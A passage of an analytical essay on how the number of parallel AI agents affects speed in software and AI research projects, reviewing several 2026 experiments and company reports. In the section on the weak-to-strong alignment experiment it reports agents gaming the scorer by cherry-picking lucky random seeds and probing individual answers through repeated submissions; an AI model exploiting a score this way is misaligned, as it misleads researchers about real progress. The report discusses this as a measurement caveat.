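| Fixing Bun's last failing tests | up to 64 | 23 test files | 0.4 |
| Compiling the Linux kernel, before the GCC comparison | 16 | 1 bug | 0.06 |

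If the pieces were independent and equally hard, the exponent would be close to 1 as long as there were many more pieces than agents, and zero once agents outnumbered pieces. The record of Bun's tests is consistent with this. In two days, the number of test files that failed on Sumner's automatic test system fell from 972 to 23, or about 475 a day. The program then needed another day and a half to pass everything on Linux, or about 15 files a day. But the last tests were presumably the hardest, and a single agent would have slowed down on them too, so we can't tell from the record how much of the slowdown came from harder tests and how much from having too few pieces for the agents.

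Agents also need to be able to identify the separate problems to work on. On another task in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, the single agent's final comparison between its program and a reference version showed six mismatches, while 664 tests were still failing. A team relying on that comparison would have had only six problems to divide. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and the compiler project could use test suites that other people had written, but someone trying to discover a new algorithm has no such list of problems.

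### Demonstrations with one team size

None of the three large projects had a smaller team doing the same job, so they can't show how much the extra agents contributed. Even a comparison with one agent would leave a good deal open. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts Amdahl's law to agents as

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/(NE))

where F is the share of the work that can run in parallel, N is the number of agents and E is the efficiency that remains after coordination. Suppose that 16 agents are four times as fast as one. Perhaps 20% of the work has to happen in sequence and coordination costs nothing (F = 0.8, E = 1). Or perhaps everything can run in parallel and coordination wastes three quarters of the effort (F = 1, E = 0.25). With 160 agents, the first explanation predicts a speed-up of 4.9 and the second predicts 40, if E stays the same. The paper describes working back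 from a single such ratio to one set of values as "unfalsifiable storytelling".

Comparing different projects doesn't give a reliable exponent either, because they used different models on different programs, and a commit (a saved set of changes) can contain one changed line or thousands. Bun's 64 agents peaked at 695 commits an hour, and Cursor's hundreds of agents peaked at about 1,000. If Cursor had 300 agents at the time, these figures would give an exponent of 0.24.

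A count of commits or passed tests also doesn't measure code quality. Carlini's compiler produces slower programs with all optimisations on than GCC does with them all off. In a review summarised in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner called it "a competent textbook implementation". The Bun port introduced 19 known faults that the existing tests missed and its team fixed after the merge. If larger teams leave more repairs for later, an exponent based on when the tests pass will be too high.

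The main obstacle to running the missing single-agent baseline is time, more than money. The compiler took 16 agents two weeks and nearly $20,000. If the agents divided the work perfectly, one agent would need 32 weeks to do the same job, at about the same cost. One agent translating Bun at a sixty-fourth of the team's pace would need almost two years. An experimenter could instead compare teams of 4, 16 and 64 agents, or time the runs only until the compiler passes, say, its first 90% of tests. The shorter test would cover only the stage when there were hundreds of separate failures to fix, so its exponent would be too high for the later stage, when all 16 agents were stuck on one bug.

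## Parallel agents doing AI research, in experiments and inside companies

AI researchers rarely have a list of failing tests to give a team of agents, as programmers often do, but they can often score a change by training a small model and measuring its performance. Most experiments with teams of AI research agents use problems that can be scored this way, so that the agents can work for days without a person judging the results. Few of these experiments vary the number of agents.

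### Nine agents on one alignment problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on an AI alignment problem in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. The setup stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

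Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute and model calls, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace, posted findings to a forum and could copy the others' code.

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours. Their experiment can't test this, because they never varied the size of the team. They plot the score against the combined hours of all nine agents, so a parallelism penalty would appear only as a gap between this curve and the curve for a smaller team. A lone agent would need 33 days to work 800 hours.

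The researchers varied how the team started. In one condition, they gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction. According to Anthropic, they suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another reweight the training data. In the other condition, they assigned no directions. Claude then sorted every idea the agents proposed into one of eleven families of method. The agents without directions soon settled on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They also progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score.

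So copies of one model duplicated each other's work by default, and a short instruction to each agent prevented much of the duplication. This is easy to do with nine agents and eleven families, but a team of 900 would have about 80 agents per family and would need much finer divisions, which agents may be bad at making. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was skewed towards a few directions such as self-training, and the agents made much less progress with it.

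Larger teams would also be better at exploiting the scoring, which would make the exponent look too high. Agents could submit predictions without limit. They tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and they worked out the answers to individual questions by changing one prediction and watching the score move. The best method carried over to new datasets in mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

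*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends the approach to ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, and adds a larger human baseline. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method in a single attempt, so their results measure the quality of first ideas, not how people divide up a longer project.

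### One agent with sixteen GPUs

Several other studies use autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the score improves. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy designed the program for a single agent following a single path and wants later versions to emulate a research community instead of one PhD student.

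SkyPilot, whose software launches computing jobs across clouds, gave a Claude Code agent 16 GPUs instead of one. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. The run cost less than $300, including about $9 for Claude. SkyPilot reports that the agent would have taken 72 hours to get as far with a single GPU, nine times as long.

The comparison varies compute but not team size, since there was one agent throughout. Taken at face value, it gives an exponent of 0.79 on compute. But the 72 hours come from a simulation. At ten experiments an hour, 72 hours allow 720 experiments, about as many as the parallel run completed with valid results. The simulation therefore seems to assume that an agent with one GPU would have run the same experiments in sequence. If so, the ninefold figure measures how much faster one agent can get through experiments,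 but not how many experiments each approach needs. An agent that sees each result before choosing the next might need fewer. SkyPilot argues the opposite, that grids of 10 to 13 simultaneous experiments reveal interactions that one-at-a-time search misses. A run with one real GPU would show which approach needs fewer experiments.

The gains also shrank quickly. The first 200 experiments lowered the score by 0.022, the next 500 by 0.007, and the last 210 hardly at all. A larger team's final score after the same eight hours would therefore understate its speed.

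Some agents fail to benefit from parallel compute. *ResearchGym* (2026) let an agent launch several training runs at once and check on them later. The agent polled jobs whose logs stayed empty, spent its time debugging, and produced worse results than when it ran experiments one after another.

Adding agents to autoresearch has not reliably helped either. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on four tasks. They beat a single agent on three, including by 21% on a programming-contest problem, but brought no gain on autoresearch. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), a single agent and several kinds of team shared one consumer GPU. The single agent improved moderately and then stalled, while the teams started more slowly. When progress curves differ this much in shape, the exponent from one agent to several can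 depend on which score the experimenter picks as the target.

### Crews of two to fourteen agents

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, come closer to measuring the exponent. Their agents have no manager. Analyst agents study past results and propose experiments, other agents run them, and any agent can criticise a proposal on a forum before it uses GPU time. The agents share a record of the best program so far and the directions that failed. On autoresearch, Gao and colleagues ran crews of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents, all using the same model.

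| Agents in crew | Agents that run experiments | Experiments | Best score (lower is better) | Projected cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 0.9777 | 26 |
| 4 | 2 | 38 | 0.9778 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 71 | 0.9777 | 8 |
| 14 | 9 | 50 | 0.9821 | 4 |

In each cycle, all agents take one turn at the same time. The three smaller crews finished with nearly the same score, so their cycle counts can be compared as the time each took to reach the same result. The crew of nine was 3.25 times as fast as the crew of two, which gives an exponent of 0.78. But the exponent is 1.4 from two agents to four and 0.3 from four to nine. Each crew ran only once, and the difference is probably due to luck in when a crew finds an important change.

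The cycle counts are also projections. Gao and colleagues had to run their agents in turn, and each figure in the last column equals the number of experiments divided by the crew size, as if analysts ran experiments too. Dividing by only the agents that run experiments gives 51, 19, 12 and 6 cycles, and raises the exponent from two agents to nine to 0.97. The nine-agent crew had also reached its final score by about its 45th experiment. Counting its cycles only up to that point, by the original method, gives an exponent of about 1.1, though the exponent would be lower if the two-agent crew also reached its final score early.

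They measured times only in a test that kept the same agents and gave them more GPUs. An experiment took 9.7 minutes on average with one GPU, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. These times imply an exponent of about 0.56 on compute, well below the figure from SkyPilot's simulation. Each training run lasts only five minutes, and the extra GPUs did not shorten the agents' reasoning between runs.

The crew of 14 did clearly worse than the crew of nine. Its score, where lower is better, was 0.0044 higher, about six times the variation that Gao and colleagues found between repeated runs. It also used its experiments badly, since the crew of nine had reached 0.978 after 34 of its own. It is unclear whether the larger crew was slower, because it stopped after about four cycles and the crew of nine had eight. Four more cycles would have given it about 56 more experiments.

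The best number of agents differed between two biomedical problems. Nine agents did best at predicting which drugs block a channel in the heart, while two did best at predicting how protein variants bind. On the binding problem, accuracy fell steadily as agents were added, from a rank correlation of 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with 14.

Gao and colleagues also ran six agents that could not see each other's work. Five of them found the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. The researchers estimate that duplicates used roughly a third of the budget. SkyPilot's agent made the same change early in its run, and both projects ended with a model of the same width. The agents must have agreed partly because these are good changes, but a company gains nothing from finding the same one again. After the first improvement, the isolated agents developed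 different programs and could not combine their improvements. Their best score was 0.9833.

The time taken to reach a target score can vary greatly between runs, as a comparison with a single agent shows. The standard nine-agent crew got down to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while Karpathy's single-agent program needed 65. But when Gao and colleagues ran the crew three times, one run ended at 0.9795 after 64 experiments and never reached 0.978. The single agent got to 0.9773 when left to run for 83 experiments. With 0.978 as the target, the crew could therefore appear much faster or much slower than the single agent, depending on the run. The crew also used more tokens, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

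### A hundred agents and a twelve-hour deadline

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran more than 8,000 agents for about 95,000 hours in total. Most used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and worked for 12 hours on one of 12 automatically scored tasks. Six of the tasks belong to AI research or the engineering behind it. Wang and colleagues compared separate agents, one large team, and many small independent teams, keeping the best result each time. Team members shared a forum, with no manager or assigned roles.

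| Task (higher is better) | Average of one agent | Best of 10 separate agents | Average of one team of 10 | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of 10 teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes in a graph | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Balancing load between a model's expert modules | 0.566 | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
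| GPU code for an attention layer | 7.27 | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| GPU code for generating tokens | 0.724 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| GPU code for a vision model | 3.58 | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |

Adding more separate agents soon stopped helping much. On the attention layer, going from 10 separate agents to 100 raised the best result by 6%, while going from one team of ten to ten such teams raised it by 26%. Wang and colleagues explain this with the bell-curve argument for the best of N attempts. In their account, a team does much better on average than a single agent, and picking the best of ten teams adds a gain from luck.

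Wang and colleagues tried teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such quick copying helps a small team but pushes a large one towards a single approach. The evidence for the largest teams is limited by having only one or two runs of 100 agents per task, and by an index to the agents' forum that listed only the newest and unread posts. A company could in any case avoid the lower scores by splitting its 100 agents into ten groups.

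All these figures are scores after a fixed time. Measuring the time to reach a fixed target would give quite different exponents. On the attention layer, a team of ten writes code that runs 1.8 times as fast as one agent's, which would give an exponent of 0.26. Suppose instead that the target is any result better than the best of the hundred separate agents. Eight of the ten teams reached it. With no successes in a hundred attempts, an agent's chance of success is probably below 3%, so a lone agent that started afresh every 12 hours would need at least 400 hours on average, compared with about 15 for a team. The exponent from one agent to ten would then be at least 1.4. The comparison favors teams, because the target was chosen after the results were known and every extra agent also brought a GPU for testing its code. But it shows that agents who share discoveries can get results that separate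 copies may almost never reach.

The agents in this study gained little from more time. On the graph task, the average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two separate agents after six hours scored 57.6 on average, so two agents working for six hours did better than one working for twelve. Forecasters assume that doubling a researcher's speed helps at least as much as doubling the number of researchers. One agent could match two by starting over after six hours and keeping the better result, but these agents didn't start over. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* also found that progress flattened, and had its agents discard their session histories from time to time. On one task, the team of agents that did this finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept their histories.

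*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to both inputs. With letters changed to avoid confusion with idea difficulty, the performance of N subagents after time t is

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = k × log(uN + 1) × log(vt + 1)

and k, u and v are constants. For a fixed level of performance, the two logarithms must have a constant product. From this one can derive how much time an extra agent saves. The local exponent is 1 when uN equals vt, and 0.57 when uN is 100 and vt is 10. It can exceed 1 when a team is small and has already worked for a long time. So if this formula is right, λ has no single value, even for one system on one set of tasks. The formula is meant to help people divide a GPU budget between more subagents and more hours, so its N probably brings extra compute with it.

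*ENPIRE* (2026) used a fixed target, which is needed to estimate an exponent, though its task was in robotics. It gave each of N agents its own robot, let the agents copy and merge each other's training recipes, and timed how long they took to find a recipe with a high success rate. The time fell sharply as N grew. Because the number of robots grew with the number of agents, the result measures the return to labour and equipment together.

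All of these figures depend on how the agents exchange results. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who assigned work and collected reports, teams of ten did worse than separate agents on three tasks, because workers had to wait for the manager. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave agents specialised roles but let them share experience, and the GPU code they wrote ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code from agents exploring independently. The two results are compatible if the harm comes from sending everything through one agent and not from dividing the roles.

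In some AI research, agents can also merge their work by averaging the weights of the models they have trained, which programmers cannot do with two versions of the same function. The four agents in *Athanor* (2026) could do this while improving a language model after its main training. From hour 21, every new best model was either a merge or grew out of one. Of the 32 models the team evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents. Merging makes parallel work easier to use, but it also left the four agents with closely related models, so they had less variety to draw on later.

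Using more agents can also sometimes make up for using weaker ones. At equal cost, teams of the small Qwen model beat a group of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare them. This is some evidence against the view that many weak researchers can never match a strong one, at least where a program can pick out the best result.

### Research questions without a score

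Unlike all these problems, much of AI research has no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the submissions' authors graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions.

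Two papers are a small sample, and the study compares agents with a standard of quality rather than comparing team sizes. It is still relevant to how well an exponent measured on a scored problem will apply to a whole research project. Suppose, for illustration, that agents can speed up the engineering without limit, but the other 40% of a project takes people as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the project can then go at most 2.5 times as fast. A team could have an exponent close to 1 on autoresearch and still add almost nothing once the engineering was done. An experimenter couldn't calculate an exponent from questions like these unless at least some teams answered them.

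### Agent fleets at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies run far more agents than any of these experiments used. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 running at once. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Yet in a September system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

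Comparing the number of agents with the pace hardly constrains the exponent λ until someone measures how much work each agent does. Suppose, with an invented figure, that Anthropic has 1,000 researchers. If each of the 30,000 agents did as much work as one researcher, research labour would have grown 31-fold, and a pace that less than doubled would mean λ is below 0.2. If each did a tenth as much, labour would have grown fourfold and λ could be as high as 0.5. If each did a hundredth as much, labour would have grown by only 30%, and even a λ of 2.6 would fit.

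Agents at these companies also assist people more than they replace them. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up anyone's time, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. That speedup would be consistent with the system card whatever the exponent for a fully automated workforce. Even work that Claude leads needs human supervision, so the real gain is probably smaller. When one person directs ten agents, an eleventh may also add little because that person has limited time to supervise it.

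The Claude models that Anthropic used in August were also better than those it used in February, and better models can lead more of the work even if the number of agents stays the same. Inside a company, the model, the number of agents, the tools and the staff's habits all change within a few months, so an increase in pace could come from any of them.

OpenAI's figure is for an input and comes with no measure of progress. Because a share can't exceed 100%, a 100-fold rise means that coding inference started at 1% of research compute or less. Researchers can't run experiments on GPUs that are running agents. If coding inference's share ended at 30%, with λ at 0.6 and a labour share of 0.5, the loss of experimental compute would by itself slow research by about 10%. The extra agents would have to make up for that before they produced a net gain, so the exponent on a larger fleet would look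 lower than if experimental compute had stayed fixed.

The input from one company also can't be combined with the pace from the other. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in input and Anthropic's finding that pace less than doubled would together give an exponent below 0.15, which describes neither company. The companies also choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and the ratings may depend on which model it used.

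Cunningham and colleagues, who concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, would most like companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders can track efficiency only roughly. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5-fold a year, but that series is too coarse to show what happened when a company increased its number of agents in the spring. If a company published monthly figures for progress, agents and experimental compute, outsiders could at least see whether progress sped up as the number of agents rose. To separate the effect of more agents from the effect of better ones, the company would have to keep using the same model while adding agents.
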